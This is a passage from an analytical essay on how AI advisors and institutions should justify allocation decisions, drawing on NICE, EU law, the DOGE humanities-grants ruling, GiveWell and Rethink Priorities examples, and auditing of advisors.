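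NICE combines these calculations with a procedure much like the one Daniels and Sabin described, and it has cited their work. It publishes draft recommendations with its evidence and reasoning, and takes comments from companies, doctors and patient groups. They can appeal if they think NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion from the evidence. Courts help enforce this procedure. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had treated the drug company Eisai unfairly by giving it only a read-only copy of the economic model behind a decision on Alzheimer's drugs. Eisai needed a working copy to see what happened when it changed the inputs. Giving Eisai a fair chance to object therefore required the kind of openness that supporters of the first view want.

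The procedure works less well for patients who do not know that they have lost out. When the health service pays for a new drug, it has less money for other care. In 2015 the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that existing services produced one QALY for about every £13,000 of extra spending. If that is still roughly right, paying £30,000 for one QALY from a new drug means that other patients lose more than two. A drug company can appeal if its drug is refused, but nobody can identify the patients who lose out when a drug is approved, so they cannot appeal. An AI advisor that gives reasons only to rejected applicants would overlook the same people, so it should also state what each approval is likely to displace.

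### What the law requires

Private foundations generally have no legal duty to explain a rejection, but public bodies often do. When officials deny benefits, "the law generally requires them to explain why," according to a 2020 report to a US federal agency quoted in *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024). English law has no general duty to give reasons, though courts impose one in many situations. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions.

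American courts also examine the reasons for a decision. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the ruling on the cancelled humanities grants, summarises the main rules. A federal agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its decision. Courts judge the decision on the reasons the agency had at the time and disregard any it constructs afterwards. In a 2019 case about the census, the Supreme Court insisted on "genuine justifications for important decisions". This is close to requiring what Lazar calls a justifying explanation, since the stated reason has to be adequate and has to be the real one. If an agency decided first and then asked a language model for a good argument, that argument should not save the decision in court.

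European law gives individuals narrower rights, but these specifically cover automated decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. In many cases they can also contest the decision and have a person review it. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful, in a case where an Austrian customer was refused a phone contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The company responsible for the check had to describe in understandable terms how it had used the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be.

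A decision can fall under these rules even if a human signs off on it. In 2023 the same court ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. If staff routinely approve an AI advisor's recommendations, those recommendations could also count as automated decisions.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also gives people harmed by decisions based on certain high-risk systems the right to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. They can ask even if a person made the final choice. The list of high-risk uses includes eligibility for essential public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules for such systems until December 2027 at the latest.

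These European rights are mostly rights to an explanation. A patient could use them to learn that a triage system counted age against them, but not to demand an argument that age should count. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes going further. When a decision has serious consequences, people would get a short letter giving reasons in plain language and a predictable way to have the decision reviewed. The paper cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly. Tyler's finding is a good practical argument for sending the letters, but it does not show that the reasons in them are good.

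### The cancelled humanities grants

In the humanities grants case, officials had a written rationale for each of hundreds of decisions but met none of Daniels and Sabin's conditions. According to McMahon, Justin Fox of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) asked ChatGPT to say in fewer than 120 characters whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and why. He did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

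Some of the rationales were hard to connect to the question. ChatGPT labelled a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes as DEI, but its explanation did not mention diversity. It gave the same label to the restoration of a colonial house in Albany because the project celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture. Other rationales were more plausible, such as the one for a study of deaths at boarding schools for Native American children. The government could not identify a case in which Fox disagreed with a rationale and spared the grant. By McMahon's count, officials terminated 1,057 grants because they had identified them as related to DEI.

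DOGE staff sent the grantees a form letter about the agency's new priorities and the President's agenda, without even these rationales. They signed it with the name of Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities, who did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. The 27 documents that the government first gave the court did not mention AI. The use of ChatGPT came to light only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

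The reason itself also failed the relevance condition. Congress had told the endowment to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including the culture of minority communities, but DOGE treated that quality as a fault.

Grantees had no real appeal. The form letter said that the usual notification process was impossible and gave an email address for "only urgent questions". McDonald himself objected that where a rationale showed no connection to DEI, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. Enforcement came 13 months after the terminations, when the court declared them unlawful. LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* reports that the court also ordered the government to rescind the notices.

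The court struck down the terminations because it found that the government had violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to choose which grants to end, not because the rationales were badly written. It did not rule that officials may never use AI to review grants. The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, but McMahon treated ChatGPT as the government's chosen instrument and held the officials responsible for what they did with it. Better rationales would not have fixed any of this, and as Lazar's argument implies, even an excellent case for ending a grant could not have given DOGE the right to end it.

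### When acceptable reasons support more than one choice

Critics object that the relevance condition rules out bad reasons but often leaves several good ones that support different choices. The hospital could give either A or B an acceptable reason for losing out. Stone and Mittelstadt similarly expect public reason to play a role in automated decisions but to leave many questions open.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a real example from liver transplants. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing livers across the United States and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance organs travelled under each. They could discard any policy that another matched or beat on every measure. Among the rest, any improvement on one measure made another worse, and the researchers left the choice to policymakers. A patient in a badly served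 region and a patient who lives near a large transplant centre could each defend a different policy with reasons that the other should take seriously.

Supporters reply that a fair procedure settles questions that the reasons leave open. People who cannot agree on whether age should count may still agree on who should decide, whom they should hear and how to correct mistakes. If a panel that had listened to patients of all ages published its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, A could think the rule mistaken and still see that the hospital had treated A as an equal. The hospital also could not switch reasons freely. If it refuses A because B has lived fewer years, it has to use the same reason next month, even if it then prefers the older patient. This constrains a language model that can argue for either side, provided that someone checks its new reasons against the published ones.

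But setting up a procedure also involves choices. The hospital has to decide who sits on the panel and how large a majority it needs, and two fair panels could adopt opposite rules. Most people already tolerate this in courts and elections. An AI advisor adds the risk that the panel sees only the reasons for the option the advisor recommends. The panel would then not really be making the choice, so the advisor should also give the best reasons for the main alternatives.

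If the panel still finds the reasons evenly balanced, it could draw lots. The Swiss National Science Foundation does this for some research proposals that its reviewers cannot rank against each other. Wang notes that picking arbitrarily often seems wrong when the stakes are high, and that people feel they ought to deliberate further. But one reason to draw lots between A and B is that it gives each of them the same chance to live. Whether that reason is enough is itself a question of values. B could object that a draw ignores 22 extra years of life, and A could object that it ignores who will die first.

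## Third view: show how the answer depends on values and leave the choice to people

If both patients have a reasonable claim to the liver, an advisor that names only one of them hides the disagreement from the hospital. Supporters of the third view want the advisor to work out which values lead to which option, then leave the choice of values and option to the people responsible for the decision.

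The advisor may know far more about malaria than the trustees do, but this gives it no special authority on how much a child's life counts against higher incomes. The trustees also have to answer for how the money is spent. And if thousands of foundations consult the same language model, a slight bias towards health could shift all their budgets the same way without anyone having chosen that. Publishing the weights placed on each value, as the first view requires, helps only readers who question them.

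GiveWell's early approach was close to the third view. In 2008, it wrote that it preferred to "leave major judgment calls to our donors when practical" and hoped to find the best programmes under several definitions of value. It later adopted a single set of weights, though readers can still enter their own.

### A conditional recommendation

Suppose the same sum could either avert one child's death from malaria or double the consumption of 90 very poor people for a year. The two options are equally good if averting the death is worth 90 of those doublings, and GiveWell's own weights have been both above and below that figure.

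| Source of the weight | Value of averting the death, in income doublings | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, early 2019, any child | 48 | Cash |
| GiveWell's current weight for a newborn | 84 | Cash |
| Other funders and governments, child under five (GiveWell's 2017 estimate) | 93 | Malaria, narrowly |
| GiveWell after its 2019 survey, any child | 100 | Malaria |
| GiveWell's current weight for a five-year-old | 134 | Malaria |

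The facts are the same in every row. An advisor that used the 2019 staff weight would recommend cash, and one that used the current weight for a five-year-old would recommend malaria medicine. They could sound equally sure. A conditional recommendation would read: "If you think averting this child's death is worth more than doubling 90 people's consumption for a year, fund the malaria programme. Otherwise, fund cash." Trustees who would never trade a life for income can choose the malaria programme without setting a weight.

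The break-even value still depends on facts. If averting a death costs 20% more than the advisor estimated, the same money averts only 0.83 deaths, and the break-even value rises to 108. If it costs 20% less, the value falls to 72. Trustees whose weight is below 72 or above 108 can therefore decide now, and only those in between need better cost data.

The same method works for the foundation's earlier choice between three ways of spending $10,000:

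- Choose malaria medicine if averting a death is worth more than 7.5 income doublings and more than correcting four cases of clubfoot.
- Choose clubfoot treatment if correcting one case is worth more than about 1.9 doublings and more than a quarter of averting a death.
- Choose cash if averting a death is worth less than 7.5 doublings and correcting a case is worth less than about 1.9.

Most trustees will probably rule out cash quickly. They can then spend their meeting on whether one child's death is worse than four children living with clubfoot.

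### When neither option seems better

A trustee may think hard about the 90 doublings and still find neither option better. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that the two options need not then be equally good. If averting the death were exactly as good as 90 doublings, 91 doublings would be better than averting the death. Yet someone who hesitates at 90 will usually hesitate at 91 too. Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that we can compare them, but they are not equal and neither is better.

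Other philosophers explain the hesitation differently. The trustee may not know which option is better. John Broome has argued that "better than" is vague in such cases, much as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. The difference matters to an advisor because more evidence or reflection could help a trustee who does not know, but could not reveal a better option if the two are on a par. Chang thinks that people in that position can make one option right for themselves by committing to it, but an advisor cannot make that commitment for them.

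In such cases the advisor should report a range instead of a single break-even value. For example, a trustee might be sure that saving a life is better than 60 doublings and worse than 120, but consider it on a par with any number in between. Some combinations of choices within that range are still unreasonable. Suppose the trustee chooses 70 doublings over one life in March, and one life over 110 doublings in June. The result is one life saved and 70 doublings, while the opposite choices would have saved one life and produced 110 doublings. An advisor that leaves these decisions to people should therefore remind them of their earlier choices.

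### Dividing money among worldviews

Large funders can also divide their money among several sets of values. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four "worldviews", each combining moral priorities with beliefs about how change happens. They focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and a concern for animals as well as people. Someone who gives animal suffering even a little weight may think that work against factory farming does far more good per dollar than global health programmes, but people who give it no weight will see no value in that work. Coefficient Giving sees no neutral way to settle this, so it divides its funding according to how credible it finds each worldview.

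Splitting the money among worldviews also makes practical sense because each has a limited number of excellent projects. Putting all the money into one would mean funding its weaker projects while better ones elsewhere went unfunded.

In 2016, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) introduced the idea of dividing money among worldviews and explained that the shares could be unequal. It later considered treating the worldviews as agents that make deals with each other. For example, the global health budget could get less money in a year when another worldview has outstanding opportunities, in exchange for more in a later year.

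This approach suits a funder with a large budget. Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors may do better to concentrate on one area, and some resources can't be split at all, as when a hospital has one liver to allocate. Someone also has to set the shares, and Coefficient Giving does not claim to have a precise formula for that. An advisor that recommends a 60–40 split needs to justify those shares as much as it would need to justify giving everything to one option.

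### A moral parliament

A moral parliament is a more formal way to divide a budget. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, has built an online version. Users assign delegates to different worldviews in proportion to how much they believe each one or how many people hold it. The tool scores every project by each worldview's standards, then applies the voting or bargaining rule the user picks.

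The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of delegates. Imagine 100 delegates deciding between the child's life and the 90 doublings. Forty of them value averting the death at 48 doublings, 35 at 100 and 25 at 134. Four of the tool's rules would then give these results, if we ignore diminishing returns:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follow the worldview with the most delegates | All to cash |
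| Ranked choice voting | With two options, a simple majority | All to malaria |
| Moral Marketplace | Each worldview spends its share of the budget | 40% to cash, 60% to malaria |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | Average the values across delegates | All to cash, because the average weight is 87.7 |

Averaging lets one extreme delegate decide the outcome. If one delegate moved from 48 to 10,000, the average would rise to about 187 and all the money would go to malaria, while the median would stay at 100. Rethink Priorities raises this issue about the people in GiveWell's survey who valued lives extremely highly or refused to trade them for income. These respondents have very little influence if the funder uses the median, but could have a lot under some other rules.

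Averaging also requires a common unit. Suppose there are two delegates, with weights of 48 and 134. If one income doubling has the same value for both, the average weight is 91 and malaria narrowly wins. But if averting the death has the same value for both, a doubling is worth 1/48 of that to one delegate and 1/134 to the other. On average, 90 doublings are worth about 1.27 deaths averted, and cash wins. The delegates' views are the same in both cases, and no fact shows which unit to use.

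These problems also affect real charities. Rethink Priorities scored four programmes under five sets of value weights. It used GiveWell's estimates for three programmes and an outside estimate for the fourth, Heifer International, which gives farm animals and training to poor families.

| Value weights | Clubfoot treatment | Malaria medicine | Heifer International | Contraception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
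| GiveWell's | 1,299 | 1,106 | 826 | 454 |
| Deaths weighted by years of life left | 1,299 | 1,387 | 826 | 473 |
| Income counts 10 times as much | 3,633 | 3,050 | 8,183 | 1,086 |
| Disability counts 5 times as much | 5,455 | 1,106 | 826 | 1,590 |
| Farmed animals also count | 1,169 | 998 | 366 | 419 |

Malaria medicine scores higher than Heifer under four of the five sets. If each set had one delegate, Heifer would still have the higher average, 2,205 to 1,529, because it scores so high when income counts ten times as much.

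Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It based the model on a survey of their moral views. The rule called My Favorite Theory favoured work on global catastrophes, ranked choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and Moral Marketplace spread the money widely. Rethink Priorities concluded that no one allocation was clearly best. A board can use a parliament to see what its members' values imply under each rule, but the board still has to choose the rule.

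### Evidence without a verdict

Another proposal is evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller set out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system shows the evidence for and against each option the user chooses to examine, if necessary in comparison with another option, whereas most decision tools recommend an answer and then explain it. It may also help to filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a version for skin cancer that shows users which features of an image count for or against each diagnosis.

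Some evidence suggests that this helps. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared this approach with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. People who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions than those who got a recommendation. They were also less likely to follow AI advice they should have rejected (overreliance), but slightly more likely to ignore good advice.

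A later experiment was less encouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) added a group with no AI help and a group that got both evidence and recommendations. It showed evidence only when participants asked for it. They seldom asked, and their decisions did not significantly improve. People may need to see the arguments on both sides without asking. These experiments measured accuracy, so they cannot show whether the method helps people choose between a child's life and higher incomes.

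Fast Forward, which supports technology non-profits, came to a similar design by trial and error while building a tool for grantmakers. Its prompts asked language models to check 18 aspects of a funding proposal and mark each as adequate, lacking or missing. Kleper reports in *Robots Dating Robots* that different models gave opposite verdicts on the same proposal, often with sound reasoning on both sides. For example, one model rated a charity's technical staffing as sufficient, while another rated it insufficient because the staff were contractors. When challenged, a model would reverse its verdict and then go back to justifying the original one.

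The team had been trying to make the models agree, but decided that the verdicts were less useful than the issues behind them. It rewrote the prompts to produce questions for the funder to raise with the applicant, such as whether the charity should develop its AI skills in-house. It then tested repeatedly that the output was accurate and useful and gave no yes-or-no answer. Kleper does not report whether funders made better decisions with the new version, but they do learn about the contractors, which a green or red light would not have shown them.

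### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

The companies that make these models also publish rules for how they should behave. OpenAI released its current Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among the Spec's five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

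Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage close to the third view. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. By this standard, an advisor should not guess a foundation's value weights and proceed as if the trustees had agreed to them.

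Earlier versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* dealt more directly with disputes about values. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports a ban on steering users by selectively emphasising or leaving out important perspectives. The *Model Spec* (2025) told models to give context on most moral questions without taking a stance, but to say plainly when something was a clear moral wrong.

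In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic describes its constitution, the document that sets out rules for its Claude models, as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, but it should avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

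Neither company wrote these rules for grant budgets, and neither forbids a model to recommend a grant when a user asks. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and give little guidance in difficult cases. The rules also describe what the companies want their models to do, which the models may not actually do, and language models rarely say they are undecided.

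### When people want a recommendation

A trustee who asks where to send $10,000 and gets back two questions about the worth of a child's life may feel the advisor has not done its job. People pay advisors partly because they find such questions hard, and some clients have no settled answers to them.

In its funding proposal *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, Rethink Priorities admitted that some donors would not know the principles in the tool's moral parliament or how to state how strongly they believed each one. It has since launched a simpler quiz that turns a donor's values into a suggested split. But on *Donor Compass*, the page that hosts the quiz, the organisation recommends its own default split for most donors.

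One user, commenting on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, said the quiz asked too few questions for them to feel "meaningfully consulted". Another commenter, on *Is EA prepared for an influx of new medium-sized donors?*, thought any such quiz was too superficial and wanted large funders to decide for themselves.

An advisor can avoid some of this trouble by asking only questions that could change the recommendation. In the example of the child and the 90 doublings, there is only one such question. The advisor can also help people discover what they value. SMU DataArts' *AI and the Future of Grantmaking* (2026) argues that AI can show what a funder has valued in its past decisions, though it cannot settle what the funder should value. If a foundation has repeatedly paid as much to avert a death as it would have cost to double 120 people's consumption, the advisor can point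 this out and ask whether the trustees stand by it. They may not, since past decisions can also reflect bias or outdated priorities.

If the trustees still want a single answer, the advisor can give one and state the weights behind it. In an emergency there is no time to weigh values, so a hospital should decide in advance how much age and urgency count. The advisor can then give a triage nurse one recommendation based on the hospital's values.

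### Who decides which values to show

An advisor that offers people a choice of values has already decided which values to offer. For example, in the parliament of five sets of weights, someone had to decide that farmed animals would get a delegate and that income would count ten times as much rather than twice as much.

Users of the quiz noticed this too. Its answers about animals jumped from "only humans matter" to a view on which a shrimp's welfare counts for 0.1% of a human's. One user, Vasco, objected that many reasonable views lie between the two, including one based on neuron counts that would put a shrimp at about a millionth of a human. Rethink Priorities replied that it had simplified the quiz after feedback from testers and that people with detailed opinions could use the advanced version. Another user found that the fund's list of worldviews left out his preferred moral theory.

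The fund's recommended split combines 14 worldviews using nine rules. Projects against global catastrophes may score very highly under a worldview that gives even a little weight to effects more than 500 years away, because the future may contain so many people. Five of the 14 worldviews give no weight to anything beyond 100 years, and Rethink Priorities gave those five a combined share of 30%. A different share could change the recommended split even if the facts stayed the same.

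No advisor can list every reasonable view, so this problem cannot be eliminated. But it is worse when an advisor shows only one view, because users then have nothing to compare it with. An advisor can reduce the problem by saying how it chose the views, letting users add their own, and reporting any common view it left out that would change the answer. A funder could also ask several people who disagree with each other to draw up the list.

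### When balance misleads

Listing arguments for each side can make a weak option look like a serious rival. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested a version of this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He showed people how a panel of economists had voted on various issues. Participants who also read a comment from an economist on each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided.

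Presenting two options as balanced is especially misleading when the facts favour one of them. If two malaria charities do equally good work but one needs four times as much money to avert each death, no view about the value of a life is a reason to choose the more expensive one. An advisor that gives two arguments for each charity hides what the donor needs to know. Coefficient Giving likewise accepts that its case for dividing money is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger than the rest.

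A conditional recommendation offers some protection against poor options, because the advisor has to name the values that would make each option best. If it can find none that a reasonable person might hold, it should say that the option is worse and drop it. For example, contraception does not come first under any of the five sets of weights in Rethink Priorities' scores, so an advisor choosing a single programme might drop it. But those scores assumed that a year of contraception costs $45, and GiveWell later estimated $13.48 per additional year for the Nigerian programme. At a third of the assumed cost, with nothing else changed, contraception would score about 1,360 and come first under GiveWell's weights. So the advisor should recheck the facts before it removes an option.

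An advisor should also say how unusual the values behind an option are. "Choose cash if averting a child's death is worth less than 7.5 income doublings" would sound just as balanced with 90 in place of 7.5, but 7.5 is less than a sixth of even the low weight that GiveWell's staff used in early 2019. An advisor that knows this should tell the trustees that the malaria programme is better than cash unless they hold a very unusual view, and then let them say whether they do.

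## Fourth view: rely on tests and procedures, not on explanations

Fast Forward found that a language model can defend either verdict on the same grant proposal. A trustee therefore learns little from how good its argument is. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that institutions should test an advisor before using it and audit it afterwards, rather than base their trust on what it writes about its own advice. They also want institutions to let people who lose out appeal to someone who can change the decision.

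People already trust many things this way. Most drivers couldn't follow an engineer's explanation of why a bridge will hold, but they cross it because engineers need qualifications, inspectors check bridges, and bridges rarely fall down.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the case for this view in medicine in 2019. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still don't know why it works.

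Convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. This reason would have sounded good to a patient who asked for one, but clinical trials eventually proved it wrong.

London concludes that where we understand causes poorly, evidence that something works matters more than an explanation of how it works. Regulators should limit each medical AI system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Hospitals should compare the system with current practice in trials and keep checking it afterwards.

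One of London's examples is a neural network that researchers built to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, which was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have given those patients low priority. Critics see this as a reason to insist on models that people can interpret. London replies that the network predicted deaths well under existing care and that nobody should use it to answer a different question. That is right, but a test of accuracy would not have revealed the danger unless someone also asked whether the test matched the decision.

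*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What reasons do in law

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) starts from the law, which often requires officials to give reasons. It identifies four purposes that giving reasons serves and examines whether AI explanations could serve them too.

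| Purpose | When a person decides | When an AI system decides |
|---|---|---|
| A better and fairer decision | Having to give reasons makes officials take more care | A model feels no such pressure |
| Due process | People can use the reasons to contest the decision | Explanations are often rough approximations that laypeople cannot use, from companies with little wish to help |
| Respect for human agency | Officials treat people as owed reasons, and own their choices | No human decision-maker remains, and a machine may be unable to show respect |
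| Authority | People accept the decision more readily | Explanations do this very well, even when the decision is wrong |

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry most about the last row. They cite research in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, wrote coherent explanations for nonsensical answers, and other work in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it included an empty justification. They suggest that a right to an explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, though they concede that they have no alternative.

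The paper's argument is strongest where a machine has replaced the official. An AI advisor leaves the decision to trustees, who can still feel the pressure of having to defend it. But if the advisor drafts the rejection letter and a trustee only signs it, the foundation gains the authority of having given reasons, although no trustee took the care that writing them requires. Trustees could avoid this by writing down their own reasons before they read the advisor's. Language models also write much more readable explanations than the charts and approximations that the paper mainly discusses. This makes it easier for applicants to contest a decision, but it also makes them more likely to accept a bad one.

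### When there is no accuracy record

London's argument depends on results that everyone recognises as success. Patients who take aspirin want less pain, and they can report whether they got it. No result can settle how to weigh a child's death against cases of clubfoot, so an advisor cannot build a track record of being right about that.

Lazar replies to London that patients can accept a mysterious treatment because trials have verified it and they have reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. These conditions are often missing when institutions use AI to exercise power. If a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

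The best answer to this objection is to separate the advisor's forecasts from its value judgements, so that nobody has to trust its eloquence. Someone can later check a forecast such as "The programme will reach 80% of children in the district." The foundation can set published rules for value judgements such as "Averting a child's death is worth 100 income doublings."

### Scoring the factual half

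The usual way to score a forecast of whether something will happen is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and the forecast probability. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.21, while one who says 90% can expect 0.25. An advisor that sounds surer than its evidence allows will therefore tend to score worse over many forecasts.

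Grantmakers' own records show how hard it is to predict what grants will achieve. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviewed forecasts that staff at Coefficient Giving had made about their grants. The 743 forecasts scored by then had an average Brier score of 0.217, where lower is better. That is only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Events that staff had thought more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. Staff wrote most forecasts in seconds or minutes. They also usually scored their own, which may have made the results look better than they were.

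GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar exercise with 198 forecasts. GiveWell was slightly too optimistic about things it thought likely and often too optimistic about timelines. It could not score some forecasts on time because they concerned analyses it had not yet done.

An AI advisor could build a record faster by forecasting the same outcomes for every grant a foundation makes. The foundation could then compare the advisor's scores with those of staff who answered the same questions. Someone other than the developer should do the scoring. Testing the advisor on old grants would be quicker still, but the model may have learned in training how those grants turned out.

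The forecasts also have to be about the outcomes that matter. GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* (2025) explains a $23.6 million grant to a charity that helps governments give young children vitamin A. It includes a 65% forecast that GiveWell would renew funding in at least three places by June 2026, and a 50% forecast that it would later estimate the programme to be above its funding bar everywhere. Both have dates and clear answers, but someone could score well on them by understanding how GiveWell makes decisions, even if they knew little about the effects of vitamin A. Donors care about how many children lived who would otherwise have died, and nobody can observe that directly.

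### The vitamin A re-examination

Vitamin A supplementation shows what testing can achieve even when the main outcome can't be observed directly. The programme costs about $1 to $2 per child per year, and in 11 large trials it reduced deaths among young children by 19% on average. Few programmes in global health have such strong evidence. Even so, GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024) described more uncertainty about the programme's effect on deaths than about the effects of GiveWell's other top programmes.

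Most of the trials dated from the 1980s and 1990s, when infectious diseases killed more children. An enormous later trial in India found a reduction of only 4%, which could have been due to chance. In a podcast recorded in March 2026, GiveWell described how it had investigated whether the old results still applied:

- It found evidence that vitamin A mainly prevents deaths from diarrhoea and measles. Vaccination has since made measles much rarer in many poor countries.
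- The trials gave children a dose every five months on average, but current programmes do so every six, and a dose lasts about four. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 17%.
- Two outside researchers found signs that disappointing trials had gone unpublished, and correcting for this would have halved the effect. GiveWell restricted its analysis to the 11 trials that would have been hard to hide, and asked two veterans of the field whether they knew of any others. They did not, so it made no deduction.

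The last check is weaker than the others because it relies on memory, and one of the two veterans had run some of the trials himself.

GiveWell now estimates that supplements reduce deaths by 1% to 11%, depending on the place, with a median of 4%. It still funds the programme, and estimates that its latest grant will do 25 times as much good as its cash benchmark. Its 2017 estimate was about 9 times, but the two figures are hard to compare, partly because GiveWell now assesses each location separately. Its researcher Stephan Guyenet said that many of the questions they had looked into "didn't tank vitamin A supplementation, but they could have".

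In some places the case for funding did collapse. In 2025 GiveWell reviewed a $7.5 million grant from 2021 that had expanded the programme in Nigeria. It had expected the first two years to avert 2,000 deaths, but now estimated about 450. The charity had delivered roughly the expected 11 million supplements, but fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had assumed, and about 45% of them, not 5%, would have received supplements anyway. GiveWell had estimated the programme in Nigeria to be 24 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. Its new estimates for the five states the charity had entered ranged from 2 to 11 times, and the charity left two of them because of low estimates.

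The revised figures are also uncertain. A 2021 survey found that 54% of young Nigerian children lacked vitamin A by one measure and 1.2% by another. GiveWell combined the two into an estimate of about 14%.

GiveWell found the original error by checking the inputs one at a time rather than by counting deaths, and it could do this only because it had written the inputs down. An advisor that recommended vitamin A for Nigeria without showing its calculation would have passed a test of whether the supplements arrived. So when the main outcome can't be observed, supporters of the fourth view also need the visible calculation that supporters of the first view ask for.

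The re-examination did not address the values. GiveWell counts each death averted as 119 units of value in its example calculation for Guinea. That weight would be no better or worse supported if vitamin A prevented 19% of deaths instead of 4%.

### Governing the value half

A foundation cannot test a value weight against results, so it has to control how people and systems use that weight. It can start by publishing its weights and funding bar before anyone applies for funding. Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if those who hold it treat like cases alike and follow rules that people know in advance.

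The foundation can then give a random sample of applications to a second reviewer who has not seen the advisor's recommendations. A reviewer who knows that the advisor rejected an application may look for reasons to agree. When the reviewer and the advisor disagree, the foundation can find out whether one of them got a fact wrong or misapplied the published weights, or whether the rules don't cover the case. Applicants can appeal to someone with the power to overturn the result, and the foundation can track which kinds of applicant win their appeals.

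An auditor can check for unequal treatment by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the director's name or how polished the English is. If polished versions usually score higher, the advisor is rewarding style. Lazar recommends such comparisons but warns that they can miss discrimination, because a system may infer someone's race from details the auditor left unchanged. Even an audit that finds no unequal treatment cannot show that the rule is fair. For example, a foundation that gave no weight to relief from disability would treat all clubfoot charities equally, because it would reject them all.

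The December 2024 vitamin A grant shows how an outsider can use published rules to check a funder's decisions. GiveWell set its bar at 8 times the benchmark and stopped funding Côte d'Ivoire, which it estimated at 5.7. It kept funding Burkina Faso, at 6.9, and the Nigerian state of Adamawa, at 7.8, for reasons outside its model, and acknowledged that this was subjective. It postponed a decision on another Nigerian state, Nasarawa, at 6.7, partly because it had not spoken to a government official there, although it had not recently spoken to one in Burkina Faso or Adamawa either.

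The difference may be justified. Burkina Faso had a recent national survey in which two measures showed high rates of vitamin A deficiency. An auditor could ask GiveWell whether such a survey would also be enough to save the next programme that falls just below the bar.

### Justifying the system instead of the single decision

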